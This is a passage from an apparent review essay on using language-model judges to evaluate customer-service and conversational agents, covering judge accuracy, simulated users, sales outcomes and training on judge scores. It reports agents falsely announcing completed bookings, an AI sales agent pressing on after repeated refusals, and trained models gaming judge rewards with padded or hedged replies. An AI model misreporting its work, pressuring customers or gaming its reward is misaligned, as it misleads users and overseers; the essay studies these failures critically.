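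Giving the judges the specification may have helped a little. When they saw the whole conversation both with and without it, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama's stayed the same. Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it, since Sonnet scored 0.640 without the specification and 0.632 with it, but the 0.640 comes from the prompt that also left out the closing message.

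Even so, 0.632 is low for a judge that has both the expected actions and the actual ones. Missing evidence may partly explain this. The paper's appendix describes transcripts with tool inputs cut off after 200 characters and results after 300. If the judges read these transcripts, they may not have seen some details that separate a correct booking from a wrong one.

### Confident language as the cause

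Advani argues that judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the task is done. As support, the paper reports that every judge, under every prompt, gave higher failure scores to failures the agent admitted than to failures it presented as successes. For three judges, the average difference was between 0.27 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a careful human reader would probably show the same pattern, because an admission of failure leaves little doubt about the outcome. The difference shows that admissions help judges, not that claims of success mislead them.

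Removing the closing message is a better test. Four of the five judges improved, but none by more than 0.08. With all of the agent's prose removed, the best score was only 0.605. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success and left the tool records unchanged. This changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Sonnet in 11 of 45 cases each. Confident wording therefore misleads judges some of the time, but it can't be the main reason for their low scores, which stayed low when the prose was removed.

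The labels may be another reason, because searching for phrases can show that an agent claimed something but not that the claim was false. Suppose an agent cancels a reservation that the airline's policy says can't be cancelled, then writes, "Your reservation has been cancelled." The statement is true, but the search labels it a false success because the task failed. A judge couldn't know that the cancellation was wrong without seeing the policy, and the prompts in the paper's appendix don't include it. A faulty answer key would cause a worse error, because an agent that did everything correctly would count as a false success.

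Human annotators checked 200 of the labels against the full conversations and agreed with 91.5% of them (kappa 0.86), which suggests that the search classifies closing messages well. However, the paper doesn't attribute any of the 17 disagreements to a claim being true, so the annotators may also have judged the wording without checking the claims.

### Comparison with simple text classifiers

Advani also trained simple classifiers to recognise false successes. They count words and pairs of words, weight rarer ones more heavily, and learn which combinations go with each label. On tasks that were not in their training data, two of these classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83, and a much larger neural network did no better.

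The word-counting classifiers learned from labelled examples of the same benchmark, which the judges never saw, so their results don't show that counting words is a better way to judge a conversation. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70.

The way the paper selects false successes also favours the classifiers. Its search finds them by looking for a confident phrase in the closing message, but real successes did not need to contain one. If half of the real successes contained such a phrase, a program that flagged every message with one would have an AUROC of 0.75 without any information about the database. The same selection lowers the score of any judge that treats confident wording as a sign of success.

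Advani tried to rule this out by training a classifier on everything except the closing message. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. But these scores are close to those from tests where training and test data shared tasks, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. The advantage over judges is probably real on this benchmark, but its size is uncertain.

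The paper's practical comparison is more misleading because it uses samples with very different shares of false successes. If staff review the 10% of conversations with the highest scores, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. The share of false successes in each sample is the share of conversations flagged, times the precision (the fraction of flags that are right), divided by the share of false successes caught. This is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, for the classifier's sample and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the judge's sample could catch only about 22% of its false successes.

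A second dataset needs no phrase search because it comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps where agents record in a database whether they think they succeeded. Agents recorded a success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. This is good evidence that false success is common, at least for the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure. It is weaker evidence about judges. Their best AUROC was 0.54, but this measured how well they separated false successes from failures the agent had recorded as failures. The agent had failed in every run, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" each time, with the same confidence, would have scored 0.5.

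False success may be rare in telecom (15 of 442 failures) because customers there can look at their own phones and contradict an agent that wrongly says the problem is fixed, rather than because the agents are better. Advani presents this as a hypothesis, since only one of the three domains works this way and it also differs from the others in its tasks and policy. Letting airline customers look up their own reservations could test this.

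These results come from a workshop paper by a single author, and all five judges are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer models. The nearest later evidence is *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), in which judges decide from screenshots whether an agent completed a task on a phone. The paper classifies one set of persistent errors for GPT-5-mini and another for a Qwen model. Some judges accepted a screen that merely resembled the right one, or a task that was only partly complete. A stronger model might avoid such errors. In other cases, the agent had succeeded but the change, such as a deleted database entry, was not visible on the screen, so no model could have seen it in the screenshots.

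### Checking one requirement at a time

Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) split that decision into separate checks against grading notes, which are short statements of what the agent should do, such as enable Wi-Fi or cancel a particular reservation. The judge, GPT-4.1, receives one note with the full record of the conversation and tool calls, and decides whether the agent did what the note describes. They instruct the judge not to count an action that the agent only claims to have taken. The judge makes each decision several times, and they use the majority verdict.

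A human rater checked some of these verdicts on tasks from tau2-bench's airline domain and from ToolSandbox, another benchmark for agents that use tools. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each agent, with the number of notes in brackets.

| Agent | Airline tasks | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 (42) | 0.92 (31) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (37) | 0.60 (40) |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 (27) | 0.80 (32) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 (30) | 0.94 (35) |

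Agreement was high for most agents and lowest when GPT-4.1 judged an agent based on GPT-4.1. The judge might be more lenient towards its own model's work, but with so few notes, a handful of difficult cases could produce the same result. Chong and colleagues also counted the judge as correct whenever the human rater found a case ambiguous, which raises all the agreement values by an unknown amount.

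These kappas measure something different from Advani's results, despite seeming to contradict them. The human rater read the same record as the judge, so both could have accepted an action that never reached the database. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a failed change that leaves no trace in the record.

They did not compare the judge's verdicts directly with the database, but they ran the same tasks under both grading systems. With 20 attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 57% of the airline tasks at least once under the benchmark's original grading. Under the grading notes, it solved 81% with a simulated expert customer and 71% with a simulated novice. The judge may have been too lenient, or the different simulated customers may have made the tasks easier. GPT-4o-mini's original figure of 67% fell between its two figures under the grading notes, so leniency is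 unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer conversations, in which a customer pursues several goals at once, some of which depend on others. For example, the customer may need to know a flight's arrival time before reserving dinner. One of the researchers reviewed 2,880 of the judge's decisions from 100 conversations.

| Decision | Number reviewed | Agreement |
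|---|---|---|
| Whether one goal depends on another | 650 | 96.8% |
| Whether the context supports an unprompted step | 190 | 95.3% |
| Whether a goal's status has changed | 1,850 | 94.2% |
| Whether an unprompted step is beneficial | 190 | 81.6% |

Overall agreement was 94.0%, mostly because decisions about goal status make up almost two thirds of the total. Agreement was lowest, at 81.6%, on whether an unprompted step, such as a reminder about a pending booking, was beneficial. If the judge and the reviewer each said yes about 60% of the time, close to the share of steps the judge approved, that agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.62. A judge can find the pending booking in the text, but deciding whether the customer would want a reminder is a planning judgement. Zhang and colleagues advise caution with this score, and a single reviewer can't show how far other people would agree.

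Their main experiment also shows how much it helps to know what to look for. Five models read the medium-length conversations, identified the customer's goals and gave the status of each. The models' F1 scores for finding the goals were only 52% to 72%, but they gave the correct status for 82% to 94% of the goals they found. A model given a grading note that states a goal can skip the harder step of finding it, which a model asked only whether a conversation went well has to do first.

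*ATOD*'s conversations are synthetic, with no booking system behind them. If a speaker says that a flight is booked, the benchmark counts it as booked. The 94.0% therefore measures how well the judge follows what speakers say, but not whether it would notice a false claim.

### Asking for missing information

Exchanging information also includes asking for it. The reply to the bereaved woman failed partly because nobody asked for her booking number. A judge can easily see whether a reply contains a question, and the judge in Kumar and colleagues' study matched experts well on whether a supporter encouraged the other person to elaborate. Judging whether a question was needed is harder, because that depends on how much difference the answer could make.

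HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations made with 262 physicians (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Physicians read model replies and marked whether each one met a stated criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Of seven groups of criteria, they disagreed most on seeking context, or whether a reply should ask for missing information (30.0%), then on emergency referrals (25.8%), and least on expressing uncertainty appropriately (19.2%).

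A disagreement rate of 22.5% is high given that the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. Since nearly all cases had two physicians, kappa is roughly 0.36.

Missing information seems to cause part of the disagreement. For a subset of conversations, physicians had separately decided as a group what kind of uncertainty was present. The marks differed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians may fill a gap in the patient's story with different assumptions and then disagree about whether the reply needed a follow-up question. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

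GPT-4.1, judging the same criteria, had an F1 of 0.709 averaged over "met" and "not met". Physicians compared with one another averaged between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute its score mainly to disagreement among the physicians. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the model erred on the same cases where the physicians disagreed.

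Medical examinations avoid much of this problem by listing the necessary questions in advance. In one French exam, a student plays the doctor in a short consultation and an evaluator ticks items on a checklist, such as asking about allergies. Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, recorded students practising for this exam and had GPT-4o-mini complete the checklists from transcripts. The model's scores and the human evaluators' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.41 over 67 consultations, and 0.85 in the scenarios that involved only a patient and no documents to analyse.

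A judge that reads only a transcript can't tell whether a student interpreted an X-ray correctly, which probably explains some of the difference. But Bonzi and colleagues don't report how many consultations remained in the second group, and the evaluators were fellow students, so the 0.85 result is promising but not firm.

Another part of the study provides a stronger check, because the researchers controlled how much information was exchanged. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the doctor and gave it all, half or a quarter of the checklist. The judge's average checklist scores were 87%, 46% and 26%, which closely matched the changes in the checklist. Its score for the conversation's coherence fell only from 4.28 to 4.26 out of 5 when the researchers halved the checklist, so the judge could evidently tell a consultation that covered less from one that was badly constructed.

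The results give little evidence that the same judge can score language quality. On 12 conversations, its naturalness scores correlated at 0.08 with the average human rating. The human raters also barely agreed with one another (intraclass correlation 0.13), so the judge had no reliable standard to match.

### Said and true

Suppose the airline's agent had instead told the woman, "I have moved your ticket to tomorrow, and there is no fee." A judge can confirm from the transcript that she received this information, but it needs the booking record to check whether the ticket was moved and the airline's policy to check whether the fee should have been waived. Checklists and grading notes improve the first kind of check by listing the statements or actions the judge should look for. They help with the other two only if the judge also has the record and the policy.

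Tau2-bench uses a rule to search the agent's messages for the required facts and a separate comparison to check the database. It can therefore catch both an agent that changes a ticket without telling the customer and one that announces a change it never made. A judge's single score for "task completed" combines the two checks, so a clear and complete message can hide the fact that the change was never made.

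One remedy is to have a program establish the facts and have the judge only interpret the text. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that have to read a collection of files and report on it. A program records which files the agent opened, so the judge doesn't have to infer this from a confident report. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the record with the agent's final report and decides whether the report falsely claims that the agent read everything, admits that it didn't, or leaves out the gap.

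Another remedy is to let the judge look up the facts itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for judges that can inspect the environment in which an agent worked. For the woman's ticket, a judge with access to the reservation could compare it with the agent's message, but it would still need the fare rules to tell whether the agent was right to promise no fee.

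## Judge scores compared with what real customers say and buy

A booking record shows whether an agent changed a ticket, but not whether the customer found the conversation tiresome or would use the service again. Researchers can ask customers about this in a survey and check judges against their answers, or against later behaviour such as purchases and refund requests. In the main survey study, a typical model rated the experience of a service conversation higher than the people who had it did. Some judge scores correlate with purchases, but the evidence comes from 60 conversations, and customers sometimes buy under pressure.

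### People in place of the simulated customer

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 US adults to replace the simulated customer in tau-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench. Each participant chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, following written instructions such as to return an air purifier. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 airline and retail tasks, producing 495 conversations.

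A simulated customer talks with the agent and can also rate it afterwards, as any other judge would. In conversation, the 31 models in the study were generally more polite and forthcoming than people. The models also gave higher ratings, but this can't simply be because their own conversations went more smoothly, since according to the study's method, people and models rated the same conversations.

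After each conversation, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions:

- Did the agent complete the task? (no, because of a policy that it clearly explained; no, it failed; partially; yes; fully, exceeding expectations)
- How efficient was it? (four options)
- Did it ask too few clarifying questions, too many, or about the right number?
- How much effort did it take to answer them? (low, medium, high)
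- Did the agent feel human-like? (no, partially, yes)
- How smooth was the interaction while the agent was clarifying the request? (four options)
- How good was its overall performance? (1 to 5)
- Would you use this agent again for a similar problem? (five options)

Two open questions asked for examples of the agent's behaviour and for possible improvements. No question asked whether the agent acknowledged the customer's feelings, so the survey tests how well judges estimate a customer's general experience, not how well they score empathy.

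The participants were real people pretending to be customers. Because they had nothing at stake, they may have been more forgiving than real customers, for example if an agent lost their refund, or they may have lost patience sooner.

The researchers also had GPT-5 screen the participants' work, partly on whether the survey answers reflected the conversation, and kept only the conversations it passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject people whose ratings differed from its own, the true gap between models and people is wider than the reported one.

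### Errors on individual questions

Zhou, Sun and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was near the average for the 31 models. The table shows the difference between its average rating and the participants'. The last column gives this difference as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest answers, treating the answers as evenly spaced.

| Question | GPT-5.1's average minus people's | Share of the scale |
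|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (3 options) | +1.11 | +55% |
| Willingness to use the agent again (5 options) | +0.83 | +21% |
| Overall performance (5 options) | about +0.7 | +18% |
| Task success (5 options) | −0.15 | −4% |

GPT-5.1 also gave higher ratings than people did on the other questions about the experience, but the differences were smaller. Its average was closest to people's on task success, which it rated slightly lower than they did.

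The average difference can be small even when the model misjudges which tasks succeeded, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If it had marked ten failures as successes and ten successes as failures, its average would have been exactly right. GPT-5.1's absolute error, which prevents this cancellation, averaged 28% of the scale across the survey.

The large error on human-likeness may be partly due to what the participants saw. The chat window displayed the agent's tool calls and intermediate reasoning, which some participants said made its replies seem verbose. Participants also had to wait for each reply and answer it, whereas the model only read the finished conversation. As with recipients' ratings of empathy, the transcript may leave out some of the experience.

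The 27 general-purpose models had average absolute errors of between 22% and 31% of the scale. A rater who always chose the middle of a five-option scale would be off by 30% on average if people used all five options equally often, and by less if they favoured the middle. More capable models were no more accurate. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and old model, had the lowest error, while GPT-5's was 25.5%. Three of the four models trained specifically to imitate people had larger errors than any general-purpose model.

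The study compares these errors with a difference of 2.6% between groups of human participants, which is probably not a fair benchmark. Neighbouring answers on a five-option question are 25% of the scale apart, so an average difference of 2.6% between individuals would require them to choose the same answer at least nine times in ten. That is implausible for strangers who had separate conversations with the agent. The 2.6% is more likely the difference between group averages, in which individual differences cancel out.

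*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Simulated users were given a profile of a person's background and writing style, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings and can be high even if simulated users give higher scores than people do.

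### Correct outcomes and good conversations

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also compared the participants' answers with tau-bench's database check. People called the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and in no more than 67% of those that passed. The association between their answers and the check was weak (Cramér's V of 0.168, on a scale from 0 to 1). Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance had almost the same distribution whether the conversation passed or failed.

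Some of this disagreement occurs when no one has made a mistake. If a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules don't let her cancel, the agent should refuse and explain why. When it does, the database correctly stays unchanged and the conversation passes the check, but the customer truthfully reports that she didn't get what she wanted. Of the conversations in which participants said a policy had prevented the task from being completed, 81% passed the check.

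In other cases, the customer may not know about a false success, or may have forgotten to request one of the changes in the instructions. The check can also be wrong, because it accepts only one final state even if another solution would have suited the customer just as well. The percentages don't show how often each of these happened.

The researchers conclude that a database reward doesn't capture the quality people perceive. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found in *GAUGE* that perceived quality doesn't indicate task success either. Three people read 150 conversations from τ²-Bench without knowing the outcomes and rated 40 as satisfactory. Of these, 23 (57.5%) had failed the task, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). One conversation that broke off in the middle of the task still scored 4.6 out of 7.

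Two model judges' scores correlated closely with the readers' satisfaction ratings, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. A company that validated either judge in this way could reasonably use it to estimate how satisfying a conversation seems to an observer, but not to determine whether customers got their refunds.

Bodhwani and colleagues got better results on task success from a judge that was given the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, with a rubric that prioritised policy and task resolution. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed overall, compared with 20.0% of those this judge accepted. Its AUROC for recognising success was 0.73. A judge that was given neither the goal nor the tool calls, and rated how the conversation felt to a shopper, had an AUROC of 0.49.

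The researchers attribute the difference to the evidence each judge could see, but the two judges also had different rubrics. Testing both rubrics with the same evidence would show how much each change contributed. The better judge's ranking of 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their success rates, but when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time.

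### Differences between groups of customers

Customers also differ, so a judge or simulated user that represents the average customer may represent some groups badly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries complete 18 tau-bench retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. Each group had about 40 participants, except the oldest group of speakers of African American Vernacular English, which had 22. The table shows the agent's success rate with each group. The last column shows the average gap, across six levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rate with that group and its success rate with simulated users.

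| Group | Success rate | Gap from simulated users, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
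| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Because the researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, they can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

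Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each success rate with simulated users, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the simulated average is 50% by design. That is almost the same as the 50.6% success rate for all speakers of Standard American English, but well above the 39.4% for all speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluation with simulated users would therefore have roughly matched the average for the first group and hidden the worse service that the second received.

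Even where the averages match, there are errors on individual tasks. On tasks that the agent never completed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Some of that gap would probably appear with new simulated users too, because the researchers measured difficulty with only five attempts per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five attempts in a row about a third of the time.

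An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

These success rates come from the database check, so they don't show whether judges also misjudge some groups' satisfaction more than others'. To find out, researchers would need to collect survey answers from each group and report the judge's errors separately for each group, because a judge could match the pooled ratings well while consistently overestimating a smaller group's satisfaction.

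### Judge scores and sales

Companies that sell through conversation often want to know whether it leads to a purchase. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores with payments on a Chinese matchmaking platform. Its customers are parents looking for partners for their adult children, and they pay from ¥469 for a month to ¥1,688 for a year.

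The 59,316 conversations there included only 319 verified purchases. To have enough buyers to study, the researchers selected 25 conversations that led to a purchase and 35 that did not, all with human sales consultants. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and a purchase, and the difference, in standard deviations, between the two groups' average scores.

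| Dimension | What the judge scores | Correlation with purchase | Buyers minus non-buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation | How fully the consultant finds out what the customer needs | 0.368 | +0.74 |
| Pacing | When the consultant moves ahead or holds back | 0.354 | +0.77 |
| Empathy | Recognising and responding to emotions | 0.178 | +0.36 |
| Product accuracy | Correct information about services and prices | 0.156 | +0.35 |
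| Objection handling | Dealing with the customer's concerns | 0.143 | +0.32 |
| Brand consistency | Keeping to the platform's standards | 0.138 | +0.27 |
| Contextual memory | Remembering and using what the customer said earlier | 0.018 | −0.02 |

Of the seven dimensions, only need elicitation and pacing had correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Need elicitation is largely an informational quality, and pacing is largely a planning one. Conversations that scored one point higher on pacing had 2.7 times the odds of a purchase, or 3.2 times after adjustment for the number of messages, so their length doesn't explain the link.

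The sample is too small to show that these two qualities matter more than empathy. With 60 conversations, the true correlation could be from roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for need elicitation and from −0.1 to 0.4 for empathy. These ranges overlap a good deal, and the study didn't test the difference between the two correlations.

The judge's weighted overall score correlated with purchases at 0.272, less strongly than its scores for need elicitation or pacing alone. When Chen and colleagues raised the weight of pacing to 40% and dropped memory, the correlation rose to 0.351. They had chosen these weights from a pilot study, so the improvement is somewhat more credible than if they had fitted them to the same 60 conversations. In a separate test, they fitted weights to three quarters of the conversations and applied them to the rest. The fitted weights beat equal weights in three of four rounds, but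 each round tested only 15 conversations and the results varied widely.

### Other explanations for the link

The judge read the whole conversation, including the customer's side. A parent who has already decided to buy will answer questions readily and raise few objections, which can make a consultant seem good at finding out what the customer needs and choosing the right moment. The customer's intention would then produce both the high score and the purchase. Scoring only the opening of each conversation would reduce this problem, although a customer's eagerness may show in the first message. Randomly assigning consultants to different sales strategies would be a stronger test. The consultants' experience, which the study didn't control for, could also explain why high scores and purchases occur together.

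The selection of conversations may also have contributed. Conversations with a purchase came from a collection of 170 that the researchers call "golden", and each had at least five customer messages. Those without a purchase came from the general records, and each had at least eight. If someone chose the golden conversations as good examples, they would have scored higher for that reason alone.

The pilot study's comparison of scores by sale is misleading because it mixed human and AI consultants. Of its 14 conversations, four were with human consultants and ten with an AI consultant. The three that ended in a sale scored lower on average than the eleven that did not (2.48 against 2.70 out of 5). But human consultants made all three sales, while the AI made none and scored well on memory. The larger study included only human consultants, and its conversations with a purchase scored higher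 than those without. The researchers therefore still don't know whether the same dimensions go with purchases when an AI is selling.

### What a purchase can validate

If a larger study also finds that the pacing score correlates with sales, that would support using the score to find conversations likely to lead to a sale. It would be weaker evidence that the score measures pacing, because a score that reflected only the customer's enthusiasm would produce the same correlation.

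A lack of correlation between a judge's scores and purchases is just as hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues found no such correlation for memory, which they argue is because memory doesn't affect purchases, not because the judge scored it badly. But they didn't compare the judge's scores with human ratings of the same conversations, so either explanation is possible. A quality that has no effect on sales can also still matter to customers, who may resent repeating themselves even if they buy.

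Measuring success by purchases can also reward behaviour that harms the customer. According to Chen and colleagues, human consultants on the platform routinely created urgency when the conversation turned to price. Some buyers were elderly parents who had little experience with digital services and paid on impulse late at night. Half of the golden conversations showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. The study nevertheless counts all completed payments as successes.

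The same problem would arise at the airline. If the bereaved woman buys a second ticket because nobody tells her she can change the first, the airline records a sale. Validating judges against sales would therefore favor a judge that gives a higher score to the reply that left her misinformed.

Honesty can lower sales. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling customers they were dealing with an AI reduced purchases by more than 79%. Judged by sales alone, a chatbot that hid that it was an AI would look much better than one that disclosed it.

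The researchers limit this risk by adding rules to the rubric. For example, the pacing score can't exceed 1 if the seller continues after the customer has refused at least three times. This rule reflects a judgement about how to treat customers and would be worth keeping even if persistence sold more subscriptions. In six of ten AI conversations they examined, the AI continued after at least three refusals. In seven, it expressed empathy and immediately sent a purchase link, so a high empathy score could have rewarded part of a sales tactic.

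Outcomes measured later would better show whether the customer benefited. A company could count only purchases that customers keep after the refund period, or ask buyers a month later whether they would make the same decision. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) lists other measures companies use, including satisfaction surveys, customers' willingness to recommend the service, and the share of problems resolved without a human agent. Each has weaknesses. Surveys miss customers who don't reply, and a company that counts every conversation not transferred to a human as resolved will include customers who gave up.

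## What happens when judge scores are used to train conversational models

Training a chatbot on a judge's scores is a harder test of the judge than ranking, because training finds replies that score high, including those the judge overrates as well as those that are good. Three projects have trained conversational models on scores, one using scores for the content of a reply, one for a simulated person's mood, and one for success in a social task. Scores rose in all three. People liked the replies less after training on content scores. The researchers who used mood scores did not report any human ratings, and in the social task project, people's ratings supported only part of the gain.

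### Why a good ranking score can be a poor reward

Suppose a judge gives the airline's replies one point too many for each apology. If ten chatbots all apologise once per reply, each gets one extra point and the ranking stays the same. During training, however, a chatbot generates many versions of each reply. Eventually one version contains three apologies and scores two points more than the rest. Training then makes replies like it more likely, so the chatbot learns to apologise more.

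Random errors cause trouble too. If a score S is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected quality = μ + r²(S − μ)

where μ is the average score and r is the correlation between score and quality. With r at 0.5, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 0.5 points better, and the other 1.5 points are error. Training then repeats the selection on new replies, which grow less and less like those on which anyone measured r.

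The overall correlation can also be the wrong one to use. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which all three projects used in at least some runs, a model writes several replies to the same message. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Only score differences between replies to the same message matter, so if all the replies get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

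In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better replies than others. Choosing the reply GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. GPT-5 gave equal scores in about two thirds of the pairs, and when it compared two replies directly, the share of possible improvement rose to 61%. The experiment tested a single choice among finished replies, so it doesn't show what repeated training would do.

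### Rewarding a reply for its content

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. To choose rewards, they first looked for qualities that a judge could score well. On 50 samples rated by people, the scores from their strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with the human ratings at 0.34 for intention, 0.35 for style, and above 0.5 for both semantic similarity (whether the reply means the same as the real one) and information completeness (whether it contains everything the real one does). They used only the last two qualities as rewards.

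This is a sensible precaution, but 50 samples are too few to support it firmly. A measured correlation of 0.34 could reflect a true value from about 0.07 to 0.57, and a measured correlation of 0.50 could reflect a true value from about 0.26 to 0.68.

Claude was also too expensive to use in training, so Qwen2.5-3B judged its own replies. Gandhi and colleagues justify this by noting that Qwen's scores correlate with Claude's at more than 0.5 on each of the two qualities. But even if Claude's scores also correlate with people's, Qwen's may not. If both of those correlations are exactly 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's scores and people's can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

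The model wrote 16 replies to each conversation, and the judge compared each with the real reply. By the end of training, the reward reached about 1.4 out of a maximum of 2 for a version that replied directly and about 1.8 for one that wrote out its reasoning first. The table compares these versions with the untrained model and with two versions trained on the real replies. The middle column gives the average log-probability of the real replies, which is closer to zero when the model assigns them a higher probability. For the last column, two annotators chose between a model's reply and the real one without knowing which was which.

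| Version | Log-probability of real replies | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, direct reply | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting real replies | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these are averages per word or word fragment, as their size suggests, the typical probability of each fragment fell from 2.8% to 1.2% in the direct version and to 0.004% in the reasoning version. Training on any reward can make a model concentrate on a few kinds of reply, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the replies got worse. The human comparisons are stronger evidence that they did. With 100 replies per version, the judge-trained models never won, while the untrained model won more than a third of the time.

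The last version in the table shows that reasoning was not the problem. For a conversation x, a real reply y and the model's reasoning z, it maximises the average of log p(y | x, z) over samples of reasoning. This rewards reasoning only if the reasoning makes the real reply more probable, and it uses no judge. A win rate of nearly 50% means the annotators had almost no overall preference for the real replies.

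### How models exploited the scores

The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details nobody had questioned, asked unnecessary questions and repeated recent lines word for word. Some replies listed several possible answers in parentheses. This probably raised their scores because each extra answer was another chance to include the information in the real reply, and wrong answers don't lower a completeness score.

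Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would have resisted them, though a model trained with Claude as the judge might have learned different ones.

In *OdysSim* (2026), which also trained models to imitate people, some judges subtracted points for mistakes. This could encourage the opposite habit, because a model could raise its score with short, generic replies that contained little to check. The researchers added a detector that penalised replies aimed at raising the judge's score, and the detected rate fell from 20–25% to nearly zero. A human count of the remaining cases would have made this result more convincing, since a model may also learn to write replies that the detector misses.

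*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) limits how much a model can gain from such tricks. Its judge compares a model's reply with a real person's and rates from 1 to 7 how likely the model's is to be the human one. Scores above 5 earn no extra reward, because a reply that seems much more human than a real person's has probably exploited the judge. The cap works because the real reply provides a natural upper limit, which empathy lacks unless researchers set one from the scores of good human counsellors.

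### SAGE: a simulated person's mood as the score

A reward for emotional support can come from the person being supported or from a simulation of that person. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a simulation, called SAGE. A language model, usually DeepSeek-V3, plays someone with a personality, a troubling situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent to an attentive listener.

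After each reply from the chatbot under test, the simulating model uses the person's profile, the conversation so far and the previous emotion score to write the person's inner thoughts and a new score. It then writes the person's next message to fit that mood. The chatbot's result for the conversation is the score after the last turn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

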